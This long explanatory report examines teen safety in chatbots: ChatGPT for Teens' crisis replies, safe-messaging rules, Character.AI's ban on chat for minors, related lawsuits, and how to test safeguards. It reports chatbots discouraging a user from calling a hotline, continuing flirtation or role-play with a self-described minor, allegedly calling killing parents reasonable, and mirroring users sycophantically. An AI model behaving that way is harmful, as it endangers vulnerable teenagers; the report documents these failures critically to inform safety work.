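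OpenAI's admission about long conversations makes part of the family's account more plausible, but it describes the product in general and can't establish what ChatGPT wrote to one boy. If the figure of 100 referrals is right, ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger, which counts against the idea that it simply missed the signs, but the referrals were not enough to keep him safe. The figure also leaves out everything the chatbot wrote between referrals, which is what the family is complaining about.

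A newer lawsuit concerns a death that occurred after most of these safeguards were in place. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Mathias died in April 2026. His parents say he had asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days earlier, and that nobody alerted them. No court has yet tested these claims. The case may depend partly on whether the family had linked accounts and, if not, whether OpenAI should have had another way to reach them.

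### After the referral

Chatbots often invite users to keep talking after giving them a helpline number. The Institute found that many crisis replies in ChatGPT for Teens ended by offering more conversation. After a tester described coincidences that seemed to carry a personal meaning, a possible sign of psychosis, ChatGPT ended its reply with "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." In another conversation, about disordered eating, the app asked the tester after an hour to rate it on the App Store. OpenAI could turn off rating requests in any conversation that its classifiers have flagged.

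After the teen mode was introduced, ChatGPT rarely asked about the user's safety. Nearly all of its earlier replies to the 201 serious prompts contained at least one question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager currently felt faint, but only 13% of the later replies contained any question. The share with urgent language, such as advice to call for help immediately, fell from 88% to 78%. A teenager could receive a phone number and an invitation to keep chatting without being asked whether she was in danger or had called.

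There are good reasons not to end the conversation. Someone who has finally described how she feels may take a sudden silence as rejection, and if she won't call a stranger, the chatbot may be the only source of encouragement she accepts that night. But continuing as before also carries risks. Chatting is easier than phoning, so it can replace the call, and a quick return to homework or jokes may suggest that the danger has passed.

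It is probably better for ChatGPT to keep talking but change the topic. It could ask whether she is safe, find out what puts her off calling, help her decide what to say, and return to the subject of getting help if she moves on. The Institute has seen other AI assistants refuse to continue until they have more information. This puts more pressure on the user to answer but could also drive her away.

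OpenAI could test this while still giving every flagged user a helpline number. It could randomly assign half of them to replies that return to the referral and half to the usual replies. It would need to find out how many people in each group contacted a helpline or told someone they trusted, and how they were a few days later. Counting referrals would not be enough, because a chatbot could repeat the number many times without anyone calling it.

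## Safe-messaging guidelines and what the chatbot says

A distressed person who gets a helpline number from a chatbot also reads the rest of the reply. The closest thing to an established standard for that text is the safe-messaging guidelines used in journalism, which are expert rules on how to speak publicly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders without increasing risk.

### Imitation and its opposite

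Researchers have studied press coverage of suicide for about sixty years. They have linked it to both rises and falls in suicide rates, depending on how journalists handle the subject, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *Suicide reporting how journalists can help save a life*. In the harmful pattern, called the Werther effect, one person's suicide, real or fictional, becomes a model for others.

InPublishing's *Samaritans launch new media guidelines* cites research in which reports of celebrity suicides were associated with a 13% increase in suicides over the next one to two months. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. In a country with 500 suicides a month, a 13% increase would mean 65 more deaths a month.

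These are associations, and something else could have raised the number of deaths in the same months. The 30% figure is harder to attribute to another cause, because there is no reason an economic shock, for example, would particularly increase deaths by the method newspapers had just described.

Coverage can also protect people. This is called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who chooses to live after others show him alternatives to suicide. The World Health Organization's guide for media professionals, *Preventing suicide* (2023), reports that stories of people overcoming a suicidal crisis can lead to fewer suicides. Samaritans' *Suicide prevention communications guide* describes stories of hope and recovery as especially powerful when they come from people who have lived through such a crisis.

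All of this evidence concerns stories that reach a large audience. It is a good reason to keep methods out of a chatbot's replies, but it can't show how a private reply affects the one person who reads it.

### From a news story to a private reply

Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) first advise journalists to leave out the method, particularly in headlines. The charity also asks them to mention that suicide is preventable and to list sources of support. WHO gives similar advice, and both organisations warn against sensational coverage and against blaming a death on a single cause.

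Orygen, an Australian youth mental-health organisation, adapted this kind of advice for young people who discuss suicide online. Its #chatsafe guidelines also cover how to respond to someone who may be suicidal, so they fit a chatbot's situation more closely than rules for newspapers do. They are based largely on agreement among experts and young people, so the evidence behind them is less direct than the evidence on news coverage.

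A social-media company mostly applies such rules to other people's posts, and a chatbot company applies them to its own model's replies. The rules change when the audience is one person who can answer back:

| Rule for public messages | What happens to it in a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Leave out the method | Transfers directly, but users may ask for the method |
| Avoid glamour and drama | Transfers directly, and has to cover role-play too |
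| Don't blame a single cause | Transfers, though the user often supplies the cause |
| Say where to find help | Transfers, and the reply can suit the person's situation |
| Tell stories of coping | Needs redesign, because a chatbot has no life of its own to describe |
| Limit prominence and repetition | Has little counterpart, since a private chat has no front page |

A journalist can follow the rule on methods by deleting a sentence, but chatbot users ask about methods directly, sometimes by splitting the request into several innocent-looking questions. OpenAI (2025) lists self-harm instructions among the harmful requests that its models should refuse or answer safely, even when a user or developer instructs them otherwise. The refusal also needs careful wording, because telling someone that a plan wouldn't work gives them information about methods.

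The same rule applies to numbers in conversations about eating disorders. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT for Teens refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie target or to explain how to lose weight quickly before a weigh-in.

Avoiding drama is harder in role-play, where the user asks for it. When testers requested a scene in which a woman threatens to harm herself, ChatGPT said it wouldn't play someone doing that, but in the next sentence it began narrating the scene from a bystander's point of view.

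A chatbot has to apply the rule about causes differently from a reporter. A reporter can avoid writing that a man died because he lost his job, but a girl who tells a chatbot that she wants to die because her boyfriend left has already made the connection, and contradicting her could sound dismissive. The reply can take the breakup seriously without agreeing that death is a reasonable response to it. A model trained towards sycophancy is likely to do this badly, because agreeing is the easier way to please her.

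Stories of coping are the hardest to adapt for chatbots. A chatbot that wrote "I got through this" would be lying, and inventing a survivor would be little better. It could point to a real person's published account, but nobody appears to have tested whether this has the same effect as such stories seem to have in the media.

### What a counsellor would ask

Journalists don't know who is reading, so rules for journalists don't cover whether to ask a reader if she is safe, how long to keep talking to her or how to end the conversation. Crisis counselling is the better model for a chatbot making those decisions. Counsellors ask callers directly whether they are thinking about suicide and whether they are in immediate danger. They listen, help callers decide on a next step, and try to make them safer before the call ends.

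Psychiatrists have already applied something like this standard to chatbots. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). They wrote scenarios covering 13 mental-health conditions and tried both single messages and extended conversations. They judged the replies by a "duty of care" that comes down to asking whether the person could be in danger and what reasonable steps would help prevent harm.

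The chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted replies to single, explicit messages. They did much worse when warning signs emerged gradually, as they usually do when teenagers talk about their mental health. The researchers called these signs "breadcrumbs". The chatbots missed them, offered medical explanations for psychiatric emergencies, or continued with general advice when they should have urged the teenager to get help.

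Warning signs that are spread across a conversation are a problem for any standard borrowed from the media. A safe-messaging checklist can be applied to one reply at a time, and every reply might pass while the chatbot misses that a girl has stopped sleeping, stopped eating and started giving her things away.

The test also has limits. An advocacy group published it, and the four products weren't directly comparable because Claude is for adults and had no teenage settings. The researchers didn't examine whether teenagers followed the advice or what happened to them afterwards.

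### OpenAI's rules for under-18s

OpenAI had no separate published principles for teenagers when Common Sense Media ran those tests. It added some in December 2025 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

- Put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.
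- Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- Treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults.
- Be transparent by setting clear expectations.

The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, body image and disordered eating. When a teenager is in imminent danger, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

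Fox News reports that the model should not help teenagers hide risky behaviour from their caregivers and should avoid first-person violent or sexual role-play, even when it isn't graphic. These limits still apply when a request is presented as fiction, history or education.

Some of this, such as the care over self-harm and the encouragement to seek help, is a form of safe messaging. Press guidelines have no equivalent to the rule about secrets, because readers don't ask newspapers to keep secrets.

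OpenAI's August 2026 revision covered the relationship between teenagers and the chatbot more fully. According to the Institute, it says the model shouldn't suggest it has personal feelings for a teenager, claim to be conscious, or imply that it has a body. The model also shouldn't be the first to call itself the teenager's friend.

These rules are sensible, but OpenAI describes them as intended behaviour, and a model can fail to follow them. Critics cited by Fox News point out that earlier versions of the Model Spec already prohibited excessive agreeableness, yet the models kept mirroring users in harmful ways. The Institute found a similar gap between rules and behaviour when it tested prompts about friendship and growing up. Most of ChatGPT's replies after the August launch were functionally identical to its earlier ones. It told a tester who asked about its interests that "curiosity is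 my closest equivalent to a hobby."

The product's settings may undermine the rules. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, observed that teenagers can make the chatbot friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. They argued that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the chatbot says about its nature.

A harder conflict arises in crisis conversations. The Institute objects to phrases such as "I'm glad you told me" and "I'm concerned that…" because they imply feelings. A human counsellor might use either with good reason, because someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts needs to know that she did the right thing. Removing the phrases without replacing them would make the chatbot's replies colder. But it could reassure her by focusing on what she did, for example by saying "Telling someone was a good step", without claiming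 to feel anything.

### Shorter replies in harder words

The Institute's clinical reviewers found much of ChatGPT's later crisis advice sound and thought it had improved in some areas since the launch. In the eating-disorder conversation, for example, ChatGPT recognised the 13-year-old's stopped period, near-fainting and fluttering heartbeat as signs of physical danger. It repeatedly advised her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician, and refused to help her hide her behaviour.

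The replies also became about half as long, which should help someone who is too upset to read much. But they became harder to read. For the same mental-health prompts and account ages, the average reading level rose from grade 8.1 (American eighth-graders are usually 13 or 14) to grade 9.7.

Those figures come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade needed to understand a text:

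grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula doesn't measure a reply's total length, so a reply can be cut in half and still get a higher score. A rise of 1.6 grades could come from sentences about four words longer, or from one extra syllable in roughly every seven words. Longer words explain at least part of this rise, since words of three or more syllables went from 9% of the text to 12%.

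The average conceals a larger shift among the most difficult replies:

| Reading level of replies to the matched prompts | Before the launch | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade or above | 35% | 64% |
| Eleventh grade or above | 5% | 17% |

The average across everything the Institute tested after the launch was grade 11.0, but that set included other prompts, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figures.

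Syllable count is a crude measure of a word's difficulty. "Emergency" has four syllables, but most teenagers know it, so some of the rise may be harmless. The Institute's examples are more worrying. One reply used the word "phantosmia" for a smell that isn't there. Another said that a symptom "needs prompt in-person assessment", which a frightened 13-year-old may not recognise as an instruction to go to hospital. "A doctor needs to see you today" would be clearer and hardly any longer.

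Guidelines for journalists offer little help with adjusting language to a reader's age, because journalists have to write for all their readers at once. A chatbot could use the age on the account to do this, as the Institute recommends. However, the Institute found no detectable difference between what ChatGPT wrote to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds.

### The missing questions

ChatGPT rarely asked questions in its later crisis replies, which is a more serious departure from counselling practice. Of the later replies to the 201 serious prompts, 13% contained a question, and the share ending on one fell from 28% to 2%.

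Some of these prompts were hard to answer well without first asking a question. One tester wrote that a friend had sent a goodbye message and then stopped replying. The right advice depends on where the friend is and whether anyone is with her. Another tester described a wound that wouldn't close and asked only how to bandage it without her mother finding out. A nurse would want to know how bad the wound was and whether the girl was safe now.

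Common Sense Media, the Institute's parent organisation, may have contributed to the change. Its 2025 assessment criticised chatbots for ending replies with follow-up questions, such as whether the teenager would like some coping strategies, because these kept her talking. A year later the Institute criticised ChatGPT for asking almost nothing. There is no evidence that OpenAI was responding to the earlier complaint, but training a model to stop asking follow-up questions could easily produce this result.

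The two criticisms are compatible because the questions serve different purposes. "Have you taken anything?" gathers information that changes what the person should do next, while "Do you want to talk more about this?" prolongs the conversation. OpenAI appears to have lost most questions of the first kind and kept the second kind in the form of statements, since many replies still closed with an offer beginning "If you want, I can help". A rule that only limits the number of questions doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

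Urgent phrases such as "right now", "immediately" or "call 911" also became less common, falling from 87% to 75% of replies across all 390 mental-health prompts. Part of this drop may be an improvement, because the Institute's psychiatrists thought that 189 of the prompts didn't call for a crisis resource. Urgent phrases appeared in roughly 86% of replies to those 189 before the launch and 72% after, based on subtracting the results for the 201 serious prompts from the total. ChatGPT had been using urgent language almost as often when there was no crisis as when there was one, and the drop was somewhat larger where urgency was less necessary.

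Part of the drop in the urgency score may also come from the loss of questions. Several of the earlier safety checks included the words "right now", such as "Are you feeling faint right now?" If the Institute's count included those sentences, removing them would have lowered the score even where the advice stayed the same. The ten-point drop on the serious prompts is still a concern, because a girl who may have taken an overdose needs to be told to call immediately, and "tell a trusted adult" lets her wait until morning.

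Asking would also help with less explicit messages. Chen's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* describes a New York Times test in which the chatbot missed some suicide warnings before reacting properly. When a message is ambiguous, a short question is less likely than a crisis notice to alarm a user who is fine, and less likely to fail a user who isn't.

### Handing over or keeping the conversation going

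Common Sense Media and the Brainstorm Lab believe that a chatbot should pass a distressed teenager to a person as quickly as possible. They recommend that teenagers not use chatbots for emotional support at all. Their best argument is that chatbots aren't competent to give it. A chatbot can't see or examine a teenager, and it isn't part of a system in which a school, a family and a doctor can act together. The longer she talks to it, the more chances it has to miss something. A chatbot that is good at algebra may seem equally reliable about depression, so she can come away from a warm, fluent conversation believing that she has already been helped.

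The case for continuing begins with why she chose a chatbot. Common Sense Media itself lists several reasons: chatbots are available at any hour, seem private, don't judge and don't require her to speak to an adult. To follow a referral, she would have to do what she was avoiding, and she may need more encouragement first.

The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after the referral. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people in crisis a helpline number and ends the conversation, and 200 of them contact someone. If it kept talking, perhaps only 150 would contact someone at once, because chatting is easier, but another 100 might do so later with encouragement. Continuing would then bring 50 more people to human help. It would also expose 850 people to a longer conversation, and about 43 of them would receive a harmful reply if the rate were 5%. Small changes in any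 of these rates could change which approach looks better, and no published trial appears to have measured them.

Common Sense Media's tests support the worry about harmful replies, because the chatbots got worse in long conversations. The tests don't show that a quick referral works, since the researchers didn't study what happened after a referral to a helpline. The argument for continuing the conversation is just as untested.

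The Institute found that ChatGPT sometimes referred a teenager to a professional and then offered to do the professional's job. When a tester asked about the age at which her period started, ChatGPT said a paediatrician could check, then immediately offered to work out whether her age was within the usual range. The Institute wants ChatGPT to stop after the referral. That seems too strict for an ordinary question about puberty, where general information may be all a teenager needs. The Institute's objection to continuing is much stronger in a crisis, because the chatbot's offer to assess her gives a teenager a reason not to see anyone else.

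The right length of conversation probably also depends on the kind of distress. Someone who believes that strangers are sending her secret messages may find new meanings in every reply, so discussing the messages at length is risky even if the tone is kind. A boy who is lonely but in no immediate danger may come to little harm by talking for ten more minutes about who he could call. If someone has already acted on a suicidal thought, the only useful conversation is one that gets an ambulance to her. A chatbot can't reliably tell from an opening message which of these situations it faces, and ChatGPT for Teens now seldom asks the questions that would help it find out.

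## Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for minors

In late 2025, Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s instead of adding another safeguard to it. This removes the need to judge how much danger a teenager is in during a conversation. Meta made a similar decision about its own AI characters. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that teenagers would lose access to them worldwide until a revised version was ready, but would keep Meta's general assistant.

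### Earlier safeguards

By autumn 2025, Character.AI's under-18 version had stricter filters, fewer characters, a notice after an hour of use, helpline pop-ups and weekly reports to parents. The company had few safety workers for a service with about 20 million users. It told eSafety that it had 37 safety staff and contractors that September, including 16 moderators.

Reporters kept finding gaps in Character.AI's safeguards. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes characters that her publication, Futurism, found in late 2024. Some had profiles claiming expertise in suicide prevention but drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. When a reporter told one character that she wanted human help, it discouraged her from contacting a hotline.

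A year later, according to Nolan, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. The reporter was an adult, so her account may not have had the under-18 filters. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, described a role-play that stayed sexual after the user said they were underage.

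These cases can't establish how often the safeguards failed, but they were serious failures in exactly the situations the safeguards were for.

### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she said in the lawsuit that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character. She alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and that the service caused his death.

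No court appears to have ruled on those allegations. In 2025, a federal judge rejected Character.AI's defence that free-speech guarantees protected its chatbots' output, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*. The judge did not rule on what caused Sewell's death.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from families in several states, including Florida. That October, CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* still described settlements with five families as preliminary. News reports give no terms and mention no finding of liability, and a settlement does not establish whether the allegations are true.

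Nolan reports that a separate lawsuit by two Texas families alleges that a character suggested killing parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time. If accurate, this is an extreme case of a chatbot's replies undermining a parent's attempt to limit its use.

### From two hours a day to none

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, which gave teenagers at most 27 days' notice. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks.

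SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company said it was responding to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Content controls can block a sexual or dangerous reply, but they can't prevent a teenager from becoming dependent on a character whose individual replies are all harmless. Harrison Dupré points out in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the announcement cited no internal safety research, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence the company had for its concern.

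The two-hour limit would have affected heavy users much more than typical ones. Active users spend an average of two hours a day talking to the chatbots, according to CNA, so a typical user might hardly have noticed the limit, though that average dates from 2026 and probably describes mostly adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, mentions reports of teenagers using it for as long as seven hours a day. Those teenagers would have lost five hours a day at the first step, although the heaviest users probably had the greatest need for a gradual withdrawal. Reducing each person's usual time by a quarter every week would have been gentler.

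On the day chat ended, Character.AI launched a replacement called Stories. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* explains that a user picks two or three characters and a genre, writes or generates a premise, and makes choices as the plot unfolds. Teenagers could also create videos and images, and EMARKETER reports that they could still read their old chats. Stories gives users much less opportunity to confide in a character, which makes it safer but also a poor substitute for chat for teenagers who came to be comforted.

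### Who stopped chatting

Nobody appears to have published an outside test of whether minors can still chat on Character.AI. The company doesn't appear to have reported how many teenagers lost access, how many got back in, or how many started using Stories. At the time of the announcement, about 2 million of its 20 million users were minors.

Court documents from the company's later bankruptcy show that more than 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts have a declared age under 18, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). These accounts may be dormant or limited to Stories, so the figure doesn't mean that 2.1 million minors were still chatting. It also leaves out minors who gave a false age.

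The total number of users is no better a guide. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* puts active users at roughly 12 million in October 2026, while the Los Angeles Times reported more than 20 million that month. If the total did fall from 20 million to 12 million, losing all 2 million known minors would explain only a quarter of the drop.

eSafety's finding that Character.AI lacked robust age checks predates the ban. The regulator also says that the company ended chat for Australian minors in early 2026, although its online guide, eSafety's *Character.AI*, gives the date as 25 November 2025. Both could be right if teenagers who had given their real age lost chat in November and others lost it once age checks reached Australia. A gap between countries would have let researchers compare teenagers who had lost chat with others who still had it, but nobody appears to have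 done so.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* says that young people still gain access by giving false ages, but calls its evidence anecdotal. A guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, also warns that users can easily enter a fake age. The guide is undated and describes the ban as still in preparation, so it may predate the new checks.

### Losing a character

Meetali Jain, who represents several of the families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step". But she objected that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on its characters.

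*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how relationships with AI companions end, presents the ban as much needed but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". Those accounts are a reason to take the loss seriously, but they can't show how common such distress was or how long it lasted.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, studied such losses on a larger scale. They compiled 30 occasions on which a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, including Character.AI's ban. For 19 of the 30, they had enough data to analyse discussion on Reddit, using about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software estimated how much distress the posts expressed each day, and a statistical model separated the result into parts:

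daily level = baseline + existing trend + background changes + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

The researchers used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to estimate background changes. Across the 19 events, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, and the language of grief became more intense. Several of these increases were larger when the change interrupted the relationship, or when the company gave users no practical help with the transition.

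The combined estimate can't be read as the effect of Character.AI's ban, and a rise in the share of distressed posts doesn't necessarily mean that more people are distressed. If 20 of a forum's 1,000 daily posts express distress, and 400 cheerful posts about role-play disappear because there is no more role-play to discuss, the share of distressed posts rises from 2% to 3.3% even though their number hasn't changed. The software may also misread figures of speech, since users often write that a companion has "died".

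Giving notice probably helps. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, a warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI interaction ended, especially among the more attached. This supports Character.AI's decision to announce a date, though the experiment doesn't show whether four weeks is long enough for a teenager who has talked to the same character for a year.

People may also take their companions elsewhere. When the Soulmate app closed, users in a study of 58 people often tried to recreate their companions on another service. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), which examined the protests over GPT-4o, found relatively few accounts of people moving to another service. Those users saw the companion's identity as tied to ChatGPT, which many also needed for work or study. Character.AI is probably closer to Soulmate, because users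 can copy a character's name and description into another app.

It isn't known how many teenagers did this, but many of the alternatives were worse. Of the four companion services that eSafety examined in mid-2025, only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff.

### Companion use and wellbeing

The case for a ban would be stronger if companion chat were known to make people unhappy. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

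People who used the service mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users. The association was stronger among those who used it intensively or disclosed more about themselves. But more intensive use overall was associated with higher wellbeing, so the purpose of the conversations may matter more than their length. People with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from the service. It is unclear whether unhappy people turn to chatbots, chatbots make people unhappier, or both.

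The same team's follow-up, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adults and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. Greater intensity at that point was associated with less time spent with people in person, which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing. The size of this indirect link is the product of the two associations:

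−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average would therefore have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this route, a very small average difference. The researchers also measured current chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't rule out that people who were already unhappy withdrew from friends and talked to chatbots more as a result.

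Of the 439 people who answered again, 108 had stopped, but they are a poor guide to what a ban does because they chose to leave, and lighter users were more likely to do so. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start nearly doubled the odds that a person would continue. About 75% continued overall, and nearly doubling the odds from there would raise the figure to about 86%. People who quit voluntarily therefore tended to have less to lose than the heaviest users, to whom a ban also applies.

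The paper is also unclear about what these 108 people had stopped using. It says Character.AI in one place and chatbots in another. If the first is correct, some may have moved to another service.

Neither study included anyone under 18 or compared people who had lost access with similar people who had kept it. The studies give some reason to worry about intensive companion use, but they can't show whether a fifteen-year-old who lost access would feel better, worse or much the same.

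### Minimum ages on social media

Australia's rule against social-media accounts for under-16s is the closest comparison. Like Character.AI's ban, it excludes people by age, regardless of how they use the service. But Character.AI lets teenagers keep their accounts and removes only open-ended chat until they turn 18, while the Australian rule takes away the whole account. A closer equivalent on a video app would be to turn off recommendations for minors and let them watch only the accounts they had chosen.

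Switching chatbots is probably easier than switching social networks. A teenager who loses Instagram gains little from joining a smaller network unless her friends join too. She can move to another chatbot alone, because its appeal doesn't depend on who else uses it. Australia's rule also covers the major platforms, while Character.AI's ban didn't apply to its competitors.

Evidence from social media can't show whether losing open-ended chat would help minors. The adults who reported feeling better after four weeks off Facebook had volunteered and knew they could return. They could also still call or meet their Facebook friends, whereas a teenager has no other way to reach a character that exists only in an app.

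A company's policy is also less durable than a law. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a new company, Smirks and Pangs, as the winning bidder for the app. The chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner was committed to upholding the platform's safety standards. The sale still needed a judge's approval at a hearing scheduled for the following week. A new owner could reverse the ban unless a law, settlement or court order required it to continue.

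### Removal compared with better safeguards

The strongest argument for removing chat is that the company no longer has to detect danger in every conversation. It mainly has to determine the user's age correctly. Removal also prevents gradual dependence, which filters can't prevent.

But the ban takes away good conversations too. *How do teens use AI companions?*, a Business Standard article with the same authors as *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, draws on 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's official Discord community. They used characters for comfort during their periods and for pep talks before maths tests, and one wrote a three-book saga through role-play. 59% had created their own characters. The posts came from enthusiasts and date from before the ban, so they are better evidence of what teenagers enjoyed than of what was good for them. Character.AI's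 Stories may satisfy some of those who wrote fiction, but it can't easily replace the pep talks.

The ban also gives teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age. Before it, teenagers who gave their real age got a filtered chatbot. Afterwards they got none, but they could get the adult version, with looser filters, by giving a false age.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use the filtered version, and 1% of them, or 1,000, have a seriously harmful conversation each month. The company then removes chat. Some teenagers return with false ages to the adult version, where the monthly rate is 3%, and others move to a less careful app, where it is 5%:

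| Return as adults | Move to another app | Harmed on the original service | Harmed elsewhere | Total harmed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | 0% | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| 12% | 10% | 360 | 500 | 860 |
| 12% | 20% | 360 | 1,000 | 1,360 |

In the last row, the company could truthfully report that harm on its own service had fallen by 64%, even though total harm had risen by 36%. If nobody moved to another app, more than a third of the teenagers would have to return with false ages before removal did more harm than good. Removal therefore seems to hold up fairly well when teenagers lie about their age to stay on one service, but much less well when they move to another. The teenagers most determined to keep chatting may also be the most attached, and their risk could be higher than these averages.

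The bankruptcy has added another risk of getting ages wrong. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. But the company can exclude only users it knows to be minors. If a girl gave a false birth date to keep chatting and the age checks missed her, her conversations could pass to the new owner along with the adults'. The sale would leave out the chats of a girl who gave her real age, but she might lose the archive that Character.AI let her keep when it ended chat. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* notes that users can export their data, so she could save a copy if she acted in time.

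## Testing safeguards and the duty to report results

Character.AI doesn't appear to have published any results from its ban on open-ended chat for minors, and most of the other safeguards also lack published results. The company announces what it has built, and outsiders have to find out whether it works.

### Four levels of evidence

A claim that a safeguard "works" can mean any of four things, and the evidence gets harder to collect from the top of this table to the bottom:

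| What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|
| The feature exists | Character.AI added a notice after an hour of chat |
| It activates when it should | ChatGPT's Quiet Hours shut the app on schedule |
| It changes behaviour | Limits that adults set for themselves cut their social-media use by 22 minutes a day |
| It improves wellbeing or prevents harm | Adults reported feeling better after four weeks off Facebook |

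The last example is a break from a whole product. No chatbot safeguard appears to have published evidence of that kind.

A safeguard's success at one level of testing is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next. The limits that saved adults 22 minutes a day, for example, produced no statistically significant change in wellbeing. Failure matters more, because it makes the later tests pointless. If alerts to parents aren't sent, a trial of whether they protect children will find no effect, and the company may wrongly conclude that telling parents is a bad idea.

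### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own evaluation | Whether replies meet a written standard in chosen conversations | Whether the standard is right, and how real users fare |
| Scripted outside test | That a safeguard can fail, and how | How often it fails for real users |
| Before-and-after comparison | That something changed | What caused the change |
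| Survey | How people say they feel | Whether the product made them feel that way |
| Holdout experiment | The average effect of a feature on whatever the company measured | Effects on anything it didn't measure |

Developers can run their own evaluations before release, when no user is at risk, which is the one advantage these evaluations have over the rest. The weakness is that the company picks the conversations and marks the answers.

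Scripted tests are better at finding failures than at certifying that a safeguard works. If a safeguard never activates in tests on 12 independent accounts, testers can be 95% confident that it activates less than about 22% of the time, because a safeguard with a higher rate would probably have activated at least once. That is enough to reject a claim of near-perfect reliability. Showing with the same confidence that a safeguard fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 successes in a row. The 22% figure doesn't apply directly to the Youth AI Safety Institute's alert test, because the dozen accounts that produced no alert weren't independent, and OpenAI disputes how they were set up.

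Ratings based on scripted tests are also hard to compare over time. Torney and Radesky recall that Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall after the parental controls of 2025. A year later, after many safeguards had been added, the Institute rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. ChatGPT may have become more dangerous, but the later test was also much larger and covered new features.

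A before-and-after comparison with real teenagers would be hard to interpret because OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, just as many American schools were going back. Homework questions go up in those weeks and late-night use probably goes down, regardless of any changes to the product.

Only a holdout experiment can separate a safeguard's effect from the effect of going back to school, since both groups go back at the same time. Chatbots suit this method better than feeds do because one person's conversation with a chatbot usually has little effect on anyone else's. When a social network locks half its teenagers out at midnight, the other half have fewer friends to talk to, so the feature affects the comparison group too.

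### How many users a trial needs

The outcomes that matter most are rare, and rare outcomes need enormous trials. Suppose a safeguard cuts the weekly share of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent by a fifth, from OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% to 0.12%. The number of users needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the safeguard. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.0015 and 0.0012, n is about 235,000 users per group.

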